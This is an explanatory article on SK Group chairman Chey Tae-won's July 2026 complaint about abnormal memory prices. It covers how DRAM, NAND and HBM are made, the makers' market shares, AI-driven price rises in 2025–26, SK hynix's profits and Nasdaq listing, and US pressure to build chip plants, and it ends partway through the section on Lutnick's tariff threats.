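# SK Group's chairman on abnormal memory prices and a possible US chip plant

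## Memory chips, their makers and the steps of production

In July 2026 Chey Tae-won, the chairman of the South Korean conglomerate SK Group, called memory chip prices "abnormal" and said they had to return to normal. The remark was news because SK Group controls SK hynix, one of the three companies that make most of the world's memory, and sellers seldom complain that their own prices are too high. Moon (2026) reported in *South Korea’s SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical* that Chey objected to lasting high prices because they would shrink the market and bring in new competitors.

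### DRAM, NAND and HBM

Memory chips hold the data that a processor works on. Two kinds, DRAM and NAND, make up nearly all sales. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory of computers, phones and servers, listed as "RAM" in product descriptions. It stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip must renew it many times a second, and the data is lost when the power goes off. NAND traps its charge behind an insulating layer and keeps it for years without power. It is slower than DRAM but much cheaper for the same capacity, and it is used for storage, such as a phone's 256 gigabytes or the solid-state drives in a data centre.

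HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is a stack of DRAM chips joined through thousands of microscopic vertical holes and placed right beside an AI processor. Bandwidth is the amount of data that can move in a second, and AI processors are often short of it. The processor has to read through a language model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to produce each new word.

A model with 100 billion weights of one byte each takes up 100 gigabytes. Eight ordinary server memory modules of the current DDR5 type deliver about 410 gigabytes a second in total, so one pass through the weights takes about a quarter of a second. At one pass per word, the model produces about four words a second. Eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation on sale, deliver about 16,400 gigabytes a second, which cuts the pass to about six thousandths of a second. Actual speeds differ because real systems answer many users in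 one pass and many models read only some of their weights for each word, but the forty-to-one ratio between the two kinds of memory stays the same.

That ratio comes almost entirely from the number of data lines. Bandwidth in gigabytes a second is the number of lines times the gigabits each carries a second, divided by eight. A DDR5 module has 64 data lines. At 6.4 gigabits a second each, they carry 51 gigabytes a second. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of an SK hynix talk to chip engineers, describes HBM4 with 2,048 lines and a bandwidth of 2,048 gigabytes a second, or 8 gigabits a second on each line. The previous generation, HBM3E, had half as many lines and half the bandwidth. Samsung's HBM4 runs each line faster, at 11.7 gigabits a second according to 박 (2026) in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, which gives about 3,000 gigabytes a second for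 a stack.

An ordinary circuit board has no room for the thousands of wires between the memory stack and the processor, so the two sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring. The short distance between them also saves power.

AI servers also need ordinary DRAM. Each AI processor works with a general-purpose processor (a CPU), which coordinates its work and has its own memory. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, gives each CPU socket in its Vera Rubin system 1.5 terabytes of this memory, according to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). A good laptop has about a fiftieth of that.

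### From blank wafer to finished stack

Making an HBM stack takes two kinds of factory, and people in the industry loosely call both "fabs". The first, the wafer fab, builds hundreds of DRAM chips on each blank wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a film, project a pattern onto it with light, etch the pattern and alter the exposed silicon, then repeat the process for the next layer. A wafer goes through several hundred such steps over about three months, in a clean room because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The industry calls this front-end production.

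Wafers for HBM need a step that ordinary DRAM does not, in which the maker etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias later carry signals up and down the stack. SK hynix makes them in the fab, before adding the metal wiring on top of the chip. One HBM4 stack has more than 20,000 vias, according to company slides cited by ServeTheHome. Stray copper can contaminate the chip, and the vias must be uniform.

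The second factory is the packaging plant, which does the back-end production. SK hynix's *Top Team Insights* (2024), an interview with the head of its packaging division, describes the division of work: the fab processes the wafers, and packaging and testing turn them into products. For HBM the order is roughly this:

1. Machines grind the wafer down from the back until the copper ends of the vias are exposed, and add tiny solder bumps.
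2. They cut the wafer into separate chips.
3. They place the chips one above another on a base die, a different kind of chip that manages the traffic between the DRAM and the processor. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies itself, on a production process for logic chips.
4. Heat melts the bumps and joins the layers. A liquid then fills the gaps and hardens, which protects the stack and carries heat out of it.
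5. The plant tests every stack before it ships.

The fourth step, mass reflow with molded underfill, is SK hynix's method. Other makers press the chips together with a film between them. Both methods have to keep very thin chips from warping. An HBM4 stack of twelve DRAM chips and a base die is about three quarters of a millimetre high. SK hynix was still qualifying a sixteen-chip version in 2026. Testing matters because one bad layer ruins the whole stack, and a bad stack can ruin the far more expensive processor package around it.

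The stack then goes to another company's plant, which mounts it on the interposer with the AI processor and packages the two together. The market researcher TrendForce estimated in 2024 that HBM takes one and a half to two months longer to produce than DDR5, from blank wafer to tested stack, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #SK Hynix*.

A DRAM fab and a packaging plant do not have to be near each other. Moon (2026), in *Why SK hynix's 'Made in USA' HBM starts in Korea*, quoted Lee Jong-hwan, an engineering professor at Sangmyung University, as saying, "The wafer is easy to move. The manufacturing ecosystem is not." Wafers are light and extremely valuable, so air freight adds little to their cost, while a fab depends on nearby suppliers, equipment makers and experienced engineers. A fab also costs far more to build. In August 2026, SK hynix approved 35.2 trillion won (about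 $25 billion) for a single DRAM fab in South Korea, compared with a little over $4 billion for the packaging plant it is building in Indiana. The Indiana plant will stack chips from Korean wafers, so gaining a packaging plant does not give a country a source of DRAM.

### The three large makers

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, both South Korean, and Micron, based in Idaho in the United States, sell almost nine tenths of the world's DRAM by value. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8 percent of a $192.6 billion market, SK hynix 28.7 percent and Micron 20.6 percent, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Counterpoint Research found nearly the same shares and ranked the Chinese maker CXMT fourth. The table shows shares of revenue, combining Counterpoint's third-quarter numbers with the earlier ones in its *Global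 DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

| Maker | DRAM, Q2 2025 | DRAM, Q3 2026 | HBM, Q2 2025 | HBM, Q1 2026 | HBM, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 38% | 15% | 21% | 33% |
| SK hynix | 39% | 29% | 64% | 58% | 50% |
| Micron | 22% | 21% | 21% | 21% | 18% |
| CXMT | 4% | 9% | – | – | – |

SK hynix led the whole DRAM market in the second quarter of 2025 with a 39 percent share. A year later, during a boom, its share had fallen to 25 percent, and it recovered only to 29 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Its success in HBM probably explains part of the decline. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, worldwide HBM revenue almost doubled, but revenue from ordinary DDR memory rose by 500 percent, so a company with a large HBM business grew more slowly than the market.

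SK hynix's lead in HBM has also shrunk. Its share fell from 58 percent in the first quarter, the figure press reports cited when Chey spoke in July, to 50 percent in the second. According to TrendForce, problems with the data signals of SK hynix's HBM4 delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter, while Samsung had been shipping its own version since February.

The evidence for the third quarter conflicts. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that Samsung had overtaken SK hynix, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein derived this indirectly, from export statistics for the Korean provinces where each company produces. According to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속*, Samsung was more modest on its October earnings call, saying that its HBM share appeared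 to have caught up with its DRAM share, or about 38 percent. If $8.7 billion were 38 percent of the market, Micron's share would have had to jump from 18 percent to about 29 in three months, so at least one of these figures is likely to be wrong. In November, Counterpoint's analysts expected Samsung to take first place in 2027. SK hynix was thus clearly the largest HBM maker when Chey spoke, but by December its lead was either small or gone.

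More companies compete in NAND. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, found that Samsung had 28 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and SK hynix 19 percent, followed by companies such as Japan's Kioxia with 15 percent and China's YMTC with 13 percent.

### SK Group, SK hynix and Chey Tae-won

SK Group is one of South Korea's largest chaebol, the family-led conglomerates that dominate the country's economy. It began as a textile company in 1953 and now includes oil refining, batteries, the mobile carrier SK Telecom and, as a late addition, chips. Its chipmaker, SK hynix, was originally Hyundai Electronics, part of a rival conglomerate, and its creditors managed it for years after memory prices collapsed. Daum's *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix* recounts that the company was barely profitable again in 2010 when it agreed to develop HBM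 with the American chip designer AMD, which wanted better graphics cards for games. The first HBM chip followed in 2013.

SK Telecom took control of Hynix in 2012 by buying about 21 percent of it, and Hynix became SK Hynix. In 2021 SK Group moved the stake to a separate investment company, SK Square, whose largest shareholder is the group's holding company, SK Inc. A stake of about a fifth is enough for control because the other shares are spread among many shareholders.

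Chey has led SK Group since 1998 and chairs SK Inc. He pressed for the purchase of Hynix when many in the group thought it too risky. Kwak Noh-jung, SK hynix's chief executive, runs the company day to day, while Chey influences the large decisions, such as where to invest tens of billions of dollars. Since 2021 Chey has also chaired the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, the country's largest business association, and he made the July remarks at its annual forum on the island of Jeju. The chamber represents companies that buy memory as well as companies that sell it.

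### The memory cycle

Memory prices have risen and fallen sharply for decades because of how the chips are made and sold. DRAM follows common technical standards, so a buyer can usually replace one maker's chip with another's, and price decides most orders. A new chip plant costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. When demand jumps, makers cannot add much supply quickly, so prices rise until some buyers drop out.

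High prices then bring in the money for new fabs. Because every maker sees the same prices at the same time, they order fabs within months of one another, and the fabs also open within months of one another, often when demand has already cooled. By then most of the cost is sunk, so a maker loses less by running its machines at a poor price than by leaving them idle. Output stays high and prices keep falling, sometimes below the full cost of production. Buyers widen the swings by stockpiling when they fear a shortage, then not ordering while they use up their stocks. Earlier busts are why so few makers remain. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, after which Micron bought Elpida.

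The most recent collapse came in 2022 and 2023. People had bought many computers and phones during the pandemic, and DRAM sales reached $26.6 billion in the third quarter of 2021, according to TrendForce data in The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Increases DRAM Market Share to 44% in Q3*. In 2022, inflation and rising interest rates cut demand for new devices, and device makers with full warehouses nearly stopped ordering. By the first quarter of 2023, DRAM sales had fallen to about $9.7 billion, according to TrendForce, 64 percent less than in the third quarter of 2021.

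SK hynix sells little besides memory, so it had no other business to offset its losses. At the end of 2022 it reported its first quarterly operating loss in ten years. In the first quarter of 2023 it lost 3.4 trillion won on sales of 5.1 trillion, and its operating loss for the whole year was 7.73 trillion won, roughly $6 billion. This slump differed from the textbook cycle because a fall in demand started it and a wave of new fabs only made it worse, but the makers reacted in the typical way. SK hynix cut its planned investment for 2023 by more than half, Micron started fewer wafers, and in April 2023 Samsung, which had held out longest, also reduced production. Prices began to recover late that year, and SK hynix returned to a small profit in the last quarter. But the fabs that the makers postponed in 2023 could not open in 2025 or 2026.

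### Contract prices and spot prices

Most memory chips sell at contract prices, which a chipmaker and a large buyer, such as a phone maker or a cloud company, negotiate for a month, a quarter or longer. Traders and smaller buyers pay the spot price for chips delivered immediately. The spot market is a small part of the total, but its price moves daily, and people in the industry watch it for a hint of where the next contracts will settle. A spot price far above the contract price usually means that buyers cannot get enough chips under contract. In a glut, the spot price tends to fall before the contract price.

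By 2026 many large buyers had signed multi-year agreements, some with price ceilings. TrendForce found that such ceilings cover nearly half of the volume that buyers procure in the fourth quarter of 2026. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* argues that long agreements could soften the usual cycle because they leave less of the trade exposed to the spot market. With these agreements, two buyers can also pay quite different prices for the same chip in the same week, so the largest customers may not be paying the soaring spot prices reported in headlines.

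Analysts often use a third number, the average selling price, which is a maker's revenue divided by the amount of memory it shipped. It can rise even if no customer pays more for the same product. SK hynix's average price for NAND rose a little over 20 percent in the third quarter of 2026 while its shipments hardly changed, and Choi attributed the increase to a shift in sales towards expensive drives for data centres.

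## How AI demand raised memory prices, 2025 to June 2026

The contract price of ordinary DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) rose about fivefold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Orders for AI data centres caused most of the increase. Their effect was so large because makers had already moved wafers to HBM and had few clean rooms in which to add production. Buyers who feared a shortage also ordered ahead of their needs.

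### The price record

TrendForce publishes most contract prices as changes from the previous quarter. Its price service, DRAMeXchange, tracks the prices of individual chips in dollars. The table shows only contract prices. An "f" marks a forecast that TrendForce made before or during the quarter.

| Quarter | Ordinary DRAM | PC DRAM | One PC chip (8-gigabit DDR4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | rising | rising | $2.60 (June) |
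| Q3 2025 | +10–15% f | – | $6.30 (September) |
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | +25–30% f | $7.00 (October) |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | +100–115% | $13 (March) |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% f | +45–50% f | $20 (May) |

Multiplying the midpoints for ordinary DRAM implies that a batch costing $100 under contract in the second quarter of 2025 would have cost about $520 a year later.

Server DRAM prices, which are included in that average, rose at about the same rate. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast that server DRAM contract prices would rise around 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, the largest quarterly increase on record. PC DRAM prices rose slightly faster than server DRAM prices that quarter and more slowly in the next.

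DRAM prices rose faster than forecasters expected. TrendForce's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025) predicted that ordinary DRAM prices would rise 8 to 13 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Five weeks later, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised that forecast to between 18 and 23 percent. Prices actually rose 45 to 50 percent, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. In January 2026, TrendForce predicted a rise of 55 to 60 percent for the first quarter, then raised that forecast by more than half within a month.

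Makers' revenue grew a little less than contract prices. Worldwide DRAM revenue, including HBM, was $31.6 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%*. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) put it at $154.7 billion a year later, 4.9 times as much. Makers probably also shipped more memory, so the average price they received probably rose to less than 4.9 times its earlier level. Revenue lagged contract prices most in the last quarter of 2025, when it rose only 29 percent. Unless shipments fell sharply that quarter, many buyers were still paying earlier prices.

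News reports often cited the single PC chip in the table's last column, whose price rose more sharply. Its contract price went from $1.35 in early 2025 to $20 in May 2026, almost fifteen times as much. The Asia Business Daily's *What Will Retail Investors Do With No Ammo Left?* (2026) called that the highest price since the survey began in 2016. But the chip is DDR4, the generation before DDR5, and it became scarce for a reason specific to that generation, which is that the large makers were winding down its production.

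The spot price of the same type of chip was $5.87 on 22 September 2025, slightly below that month's contract price. By 18 June 2026, according to DRAMeXchange's *【Daily Express】DXI* (2026), it had risen to $35.90, which was 80 percent above the May contract price. By then, few buyers would bid higher, and trading was thin.

Spot prices had also dipped in the spring. Tom's Hardware (2026) cited a report by the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes that 32-gigabyte DDR5 kits had become 27 percent cheaper in China within a month. Contract prices kept rising because the dip came from Chinese traders selling off their inventory and the large memory makers had not lowered their prices.

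Shop prices for memory rose earlier than the contract prices that computer makers pay. The German site 3D Center tracks shop prices for a group of memory kits, the sets of modules people buy to build or upgrade a PC. Its average for DDR5 kits more than quadrupled between September 2025 and January 2026, Notebookcheck (2026) reported. Contract prices did not rise by as much until the second quarter. The retail average fell 7 percent in March, stayed level in April and rose 1 percent in each of the next two months. Notebookcheck attributes this to shops having raised prices faster than chipmakers at the end of 2025 and then having plenty of stock but few customers.

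### Orders for data centres

AI was only one of several causes when memory prices began to rise. In June 2025 PC makers were stocking up because they feared American tariffs, and an older Intel processor that works with DDR4 was selling well. Memory makers had also reduced production, as The Asia Business Daily's *June DRAM Fixed Prices Surge Over 20% for Third Consecutive Month* (2025) noted. The large makers were leaving DDR4 for newer products, the smaller Taiwanese ones could not fill the gap, and for a few months DDR4 cost more than newer memory.

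During the summer, cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google also wanted more DDR4 for their servers, and memory makers filled their orders first. TrendForce's *DDR4 and LPDDR4 Supply Tightens Sharply in 2H25* (2025) described server orders as crowding out the PC and consumer markets. The shortage spread to DDR5 in the autumn, when the cloud companies increased their orders for 2026.

Cloud companies also changed the kind of server they ordered. Training a large language model takes servers full of AI processors, whose memory is mostly HBM. When people use the finished model, which is called inference, much of the work around it runs on general-purpose servers with ordinary CPUs. An AI agent that searches files, runs programs and queries a database needs CPU time and ordinary DRAM for each task. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026)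 found that cloud companies were shifting priority from AI servers to general-purpose ones. They therefore wanted ordinary server modules in many sizes, as well as HBM and the largest modules.

Cloud companies could also pay more than other buyers. When DRAM doubles in price, a phone maker with thin margins has to raise its prices or put less memory in each phone. A cloud company that has already paid for a building, a power connection and AI processors loses more by leaving them idle than by overpaying for memory. In the second quarter of 2026 the cloud companies accepted higher prices, and TrendForce found that other customers followed to keep their share of the supply.

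TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that the large cloud companies' capital spending would grow by 98 percent in 2026, with 47 percent of the total going to memory. Higher memory prices account for part of the increase, so these figures overstate the growth in demand. If spending in 2025 was 100, spending in 2026 would be 198, with 93 going to memory and 105 to buildings, processors and everything else. That 105 is about as much as the companies spent in 2025 on everything, including memory. For 2027, TrendForce expected total spending of about 297 on the same scale, with 68 percent going to memory and only 95 left for everything else.

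### Wafers for HBM

HBM uses more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM. Its chips are larger because the through-silicon vias and extra data lines need space, and makers lose some good chips when a stack fails. If each of twelve layers has a 99 percent chance of surviving the stacking, only about 89 percent of stacks work (0.99¹²). In 2024 Micron said that HBM3E needed about three times as much wafer area as DDR5 made on the same process to produce the same number of bits. It expected a higher ratio for HBM4, so three to one is a cautious figure for 2026.

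A simple example shows how the shift can raise the price of ordinary DRAM. It uses round numbers, which are not estimates of what the makers did.

1. A maker processes 100 wafers of ordinary DRAM, and each wafer yields one unit of memory. Total output is 100 units.
2. The maker moves 20 wafers to HBM. Ordinary output falls to 80 units, a cut of 20 percent.
3. The 20 HBM wafers yield a third as much per wafer, or about 6.7 units. Total output is 86.7 units, a fall of about 13 percent, although the fab is as busy as before.
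4. Suppose that the price elasticity of demand for ordinary DRAM is 0.3, so that a price rise of 1 percent reduces the amount buyers want by about 0.3 percent. For buyers to want only 80 units, the price has to rise to 0.8^(−1/0.3), or about 2.1 times its old level.

The result depends heavily on the assumed elasticity. The price would rise by a little under 60 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and would triple at 0.2. Growing demand makes the price increase larger. If buyers would have taken 120 units at the old price and only 80 are available, the price almost quadruples at an elasticity of 0.3. A fivefold increase, as in the year to mid-2026, would require supply to be about 39 percent below what buyers wanted at the old price.

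Shipments of ordinary DRAM still grew slowly, and output did not fall by a fifth, because makers moved to newer production processes that fit more bits on each wafer. The shift to HBM reduced that growth while demand was rising fast. TrendForce's *Server DIMM Price Dec. 2025* (2025) listed HBM expansion as a reason for the shortage of server memory.

HBM is a weaker explanation for the steepest increases, which came in early 2026. If HBM uses three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, it has to sell for three times as much per bit, plus the cost of stacking, to earn a maker the same amount per wafer. In October 2025 TrendForce expected DDR5 to become more profitable than HBM3E during 2026. HBM contract prices then fell in 2026 while ordinary DRAM prices rose sharply. According to GII Research's summary of a TrendForce report, some makers had begun to move capacity from HBM back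 to DDR5.

Memory makers did not move enough production away from HBM to end the shortage. HBM orders are usually settled well in advance, and a maker that let down Nvidia might lose the next generation's orders. In July 2026 TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that HBM was still taking a growing share of wafers, along with SOCAMM, a compact module of low-power DRAM for AI servers. HBM probably explains why the market was so tight in 2025, and orders for general-purpose servers explain most of what followed. Prices became extreme for ordinary DRAM and NAND, but not for HBM, SK hynix's strongest product.

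### Few new fabs

The investment cuts of 2023 left the makers short of clean rooms, and low prices afterwards gave them little reason to build more. In June 2023, near the bottom of the slump, the contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip was $1.36, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Prices Fall for Third Consecutive Month*. The price recovered for a time, then fell 17 percent in September 2024 and 21 percent in November. At the start of 2025 it was $1.35. Makers had reason to build for HBM, where demand was strong, but not for ordinary memory at that price.

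When prices rose sharply, memory makers could add supply quickly only by speeding up the move to newer processes, getting slightly more wafers through existing fabs, or converting lines from other products. TrendForce expected most of the additional supply in 2026 to come from newer processes. New fabs would take much longer, and in June 2026 TrendForce did not expect significant new capacity before the second half of 2028 (*DRAM Market Bulletin*, 2026).

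The shortage spread to storage in early 2026 because memory makers were converting some NAND lines to DRAM, which earned more, just as cloud companies began to order many more solid-state drives. NAND contract prices were on course to rise 55 to 60 percent in the first quarter. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast another 70 to 75 percent rise in the second quarter, a faster increase than for DRAM.

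### Long-term supply agreements

As memory became scarce, the largest buyers secured supply in advance. American cloud companies were doing so by January 2026, which forced other buyers to accept higher prices, according to TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications* (2026). The following month, TrendForce's *Server DIMM Price Feb. 2026* (2026) found buyers agreeing to price floors, minimum prices they must pay even if the market falls. Later agreements with several American cloud companies also capped prices. SK hynix had long-term agreements with around ten key customers by the second quarter, according to Quartr's *SK hynix (000660) Q2 2026 earnings summary*.

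An agreement of this kind uses up no memory, but it determines which buyers go short, so it can raise prices for everyone outside it. Suppose buyers want 100 units at the old price and makers have 90. If all buyers compete for the 90 units and the elasticity is again 0.3, the price rises by about 40 percent. If agreements instead guarantee half of the buyers their full 50 units at a fixed price, only 40 units are left for the others, who also want 50. Their shortage is 20 percent instead of 10, and their price doubles.

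TrendForce expected roughly this. In July, its *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) forecast that server contract prices would rise by only 13 to 18 percent in the third quarter. Most of that increase would fall on customers without long-term agreements and on purchases beyond the agreed amounts.

The agreements may help to end the shortage in the long run. A memory maker takes less risk in building a fab if it knows it will sell its output for several years at or above a minimum price. TrendForce found that suppliers were negotiating agreements partly to support future expansion. But the fabs open years after the agreements are signed, and until then the agreements leave less memory for buyers without them.

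### Precautionary buying

Fear of a shortage added to demand throughout the period. TrendForce's *3Q25 Memory Price Forecast* (2025) reported panic buying of DDR4 by mid-2025. In October, PC makers were building up stocks before the next price increase, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Oct. 2025* (2025). By February 2026, buyers were also stockpiling data-centre drives.

When prices double in a quarter, it makes sense for a company to buy ahead. But if every company does this, their orders exceed what they will use, which raises prices further and makes buying ahead seem justified.

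Cloud companies kept buying DRAM in the second quarter of 2026, even though they could not get enough CPUs to finish their servers and unused DRAM was piling up in their warehouses. Memory makers had begun telling customers how much they could expect in 2027. TrendForce estimated from this that the supply of server memory modules would grow by only 15 to 20 percent, much less than shipments of server CPUs. This gave even buyers with enough memory for the rest of 2026 a reason to store more.

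Price had some effect on what cloud companies and server makers bought. They began to buy memory modules of 32 and 64 gigabytes instead of 96 and 128, which saved money and matched their purchases more closely to the CPUs they could get.

It is hard to tell how much of the price increase came from stockpiling, because buyers seldom publish their inventories. Memory makers' inventories were extremely low, so the reserves that existed had moved to buyers. If cloud companies came to believe that supply was secure, they could pause orders, as device makers did in 2022.

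### SK hynix's revenue and margin

Operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs. For a company that sells almost nothing but memory, such as SK hynix, it gives a good idea of how far prices exceed costs. In the second quarter of 2025, SK hynix had revenue of 22.2 trillion won and an operating margin of 41 percent, according to TechPowerUp's *SK hynix Announces 2Q25 Financial Results* (2025). Both were already high, and the margin rose to 47 percent in the third quarter and 58 percent in the fourth.

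In the first quarter of 2026, SK hynix's revenue reached 52.6 trillion won and its operating margin was 72 percent. The Korea Times (2026) compared that margin with 58 percent at Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the most advanced processors and has few real competitors. For the second quarter, SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 79.3 trillion won and an operating profit of 60.5 trillion, a margin of 76 percent. Its net profit exceeded its revenue because of gains outside the memory business, so the operating margin is the better guide to chip prices.

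By these figures, SK hynix had operating costs of about 13.0 trillion won on revenue of 22.2 trillion in the second quarter of 2025. A year later, its revenue had grown by 57 trillion won, while its costs had grown by less than 6 trillion, to 18.8 trillion. About 90 percent of the additional revenue was therefore profit. Costs would have risen much more if the company had only sold more chips at the old prices.

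Micron was more profitable than SK hynix. Its operating margin was 81 percent in its latest results, Edaily reported, compared with about 66 percent at Nvidia. The difference between the two memory makers fits the trend in HBM prices. SK hynix's average DRAM price rose by about 30 percent in the second quarter, half the rate TrendForce had forecast for ordinary DRAM contracts, and HBM made up a larger share of its shipments than at Samsung or Micron.

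A 76 percent margin overstates how far prices could fall without harm, because operating costs include the gradual write-off of existing fabs but not the full price of new ones. Memory makers also need profits from good years to cover losses in bad ones. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix's operating profit every twelve days was about equal to its operating loss for all of 2023.

### The boom of 2017 and 2018

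The last comparable boom also came from data centres. Cloud companies were expanding quickly, new phones had more memory, and memory makers were adding little capacity. The contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip peaked at a little over $8 in September 2018. Financial News' *Soaring Prices for Legacy DRAM* (2025) reported that the price passed $7 in October 2025 for the first time since December 2018. By May 2026 it was nearly two and a half times the 2018 peak.

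The DDR4 chip is an imperfect basis for comparing the two booms, because DDR4 was the standard memory for new computers in 2018 but an ageing product in short supply in 2026. Profits are a fairer comparison. SK hynix's best quarter of the earlier boom was the third of 2018, when it made an operating profit of 6.47 trillion won, according to TechPowerUp's *SK Hynix Announces 2Q24 Financial Results*. That was about 57 percent of its sales, or 2.3 won of revenue for each won of cost, compared with 4.2 won in the second quarter of 2026. Operating profit in the 2026 quarter was more than nine times as large.

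Prices also rose faster than they did before the 2018 peak. That climb lasted about two years, while in early 2026 the price of ordinary DRAM nearly doubled in one quarter. TrendForce said that quarter's price rises for server, PC and phone memory were the steepest it had recorded.

Long-term agreements were also less common in 2018, and TechInsights expects the makers' margins to settle above the averages of earlier cycles. The earlier boom ended quickly once the cloud companies had enough memory in stock and cut their orders. The DDR4 chip's contract price fell from above $7 in December 2018 to below $5 by March 2019.

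## The Nasdaq listing and US pressure to invest, June to mid-July 2026

### A possible fab in Japan

About a month before the Jeju remarks, Chey was already discussing a fab outside South Korea. He gave the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei an interview on 10 June while in Tokyo for its forum, according to Star News Korea (2026). *Chey Tae-won says SK plans AI factory in Japan* (Ko, 2026) reported Chey as saying that SK would consider a fab abroad if it expanded its capacity further. He called Japan "an excellent candidate", citing its equipment makers, materials suppliers and favourable power supply.

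Most of the interview was about an "AI factory", a very large data centre for AI, that SK wanted to open in Japan in 2028 or 2029. Chey considered this more important for Japan than a chip plant. Ko reported no site, cost or date for a Japanese fab. Chey also told reporters in Tokyo that strong demand had made SK plan earlier for what would follow Yongin, SK hynix's new cluster of fabs near Seoul. Jeong (2026) reports in *SK Chairman Chey Tae-won Says Next Semiconductor Plant Location Is 'Homework'* that Chey had not decided whether the next plant would be in South Korea or abroad.

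The South Korean government wanted new plants in the country. The Korea Times (2026) noted that Chey praised Japan just as President Lee Jae Myung's administration was trying to attract technology companies to Honam, the south-western region where the ruling party is strongest. On 29 June Chey presented SK's investment plans at the presidential office in Seoul. By July, Samsung and SK hynix together planned to spend $880 billion on new factories over several years, according to Financial News' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Says He Wants Micron Rival Samsung and SK hynix* (2026).

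### The share sale

On 24 June SK hynix's board approved a sale of new shares on Nasdaq, the US stock exchange. The company sold them as American depositary shares (ADSs), which let investors buy into a foreign company in dollars through an American broker. Citibank holds the underlying Korean shares and issues the ADSs, each representing a tenth of a share. News reports often call them ADRs, for American depositary receipts.

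According to SK hynix's *Prospectus* (2026), the company issued 17.79 million new shares, equal to about 2.5 percent of its existing shares, and sold them as 177.9 million ADSs at $149 each. The sale raised $26.5 billion, or $26.2 billion after fees. Korean law limited the size of the sale because SK Square, SK hynix's largest shareholder, must keep at least 20 percent of the shares, and selling new shares to others lowers its percentage. Issuing 2.5 percent more shares reduces a 20.5 percent stake to 20.0 percent.

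SK hynix's June filing gave a maximum of 45.45 trillion won ($29.4 billion) for the listing. The company later lowered its target to 43 trillion won and raised about 40 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix prices its mega US listing at $149 per share* (2026). The total shrank because the share price fell while the number of shares stayed the same. The company's shares in Seoul lost 25 percent in the three weeks before the listing but were still up 234 percent for the year, according to Morningstar's *SK Hynix stock surges in US IPO* (2026).

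It was still the largest US listing ever by a foreign company. Fortune (2026) ranked it as the second-largest share sale in US history, after the $86 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Three investment firms had expressed non-binding interest in buying up to $7 billion of the ADSs between them. On 10 July the ADSs opened at $170 and closed at $168.01, 12.8 percent above the offer price. A tenth of a share had cost about $142 in Seoul the day before, at the exchange rate in the prospectus, so American investors were paying about 18 percent more for the same stake.

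SK hynix said it would use the money to build factories in South Korea and buy chipmaking equipment, according to The Business Times' *South Korea’s SK Hynix launches US$28 billion US listing* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix files to raise up to $29 billion* listed the first Yongin fab, an advanced packaging plant and machines for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. The prospectus gives the company more freedom because it mentions only "general corporate purposes, including capital expenditures". Its strategy summary includes expanding production capacity in South Korea, but the only US project it includes is the Indiana packaging plant.

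SK hynix could probably have paid for its factories without the sale. In the first quarter of 2026, its operations brought in 26.3 trillion won in cash, and it spent 7.7 trillion on plants and equipment. At that rate, it would accumulate as much cash as it raised on Nasdaq in a little over two quarters. Morningstar's *SK Hynix* argues that the main purpose was to lift the company's valuation, because investors have historically paid less for each dollar of earnings at Korean memory makers than at American ones. The higher price in New York on the first day fits that explanation. Chey said the listing would give SK hynix more ways to raise money and let it offer stock options to recruits in the United States.

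### Lutnick's demands

Since January, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had been pressing South Korean companies to make memory in the United States. On 16 January, after the groundbreaking ceremony for a Micron plant near Syracuse, New York, he said of companies that want to make memory, "They can pay a 100% tariff, or they can build in America." Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says Some Korean, Taiwanese Firms Risk 100% Chip Tariffs* (2026) reported that the threat applied to companies that did not commit to more production in the United States.

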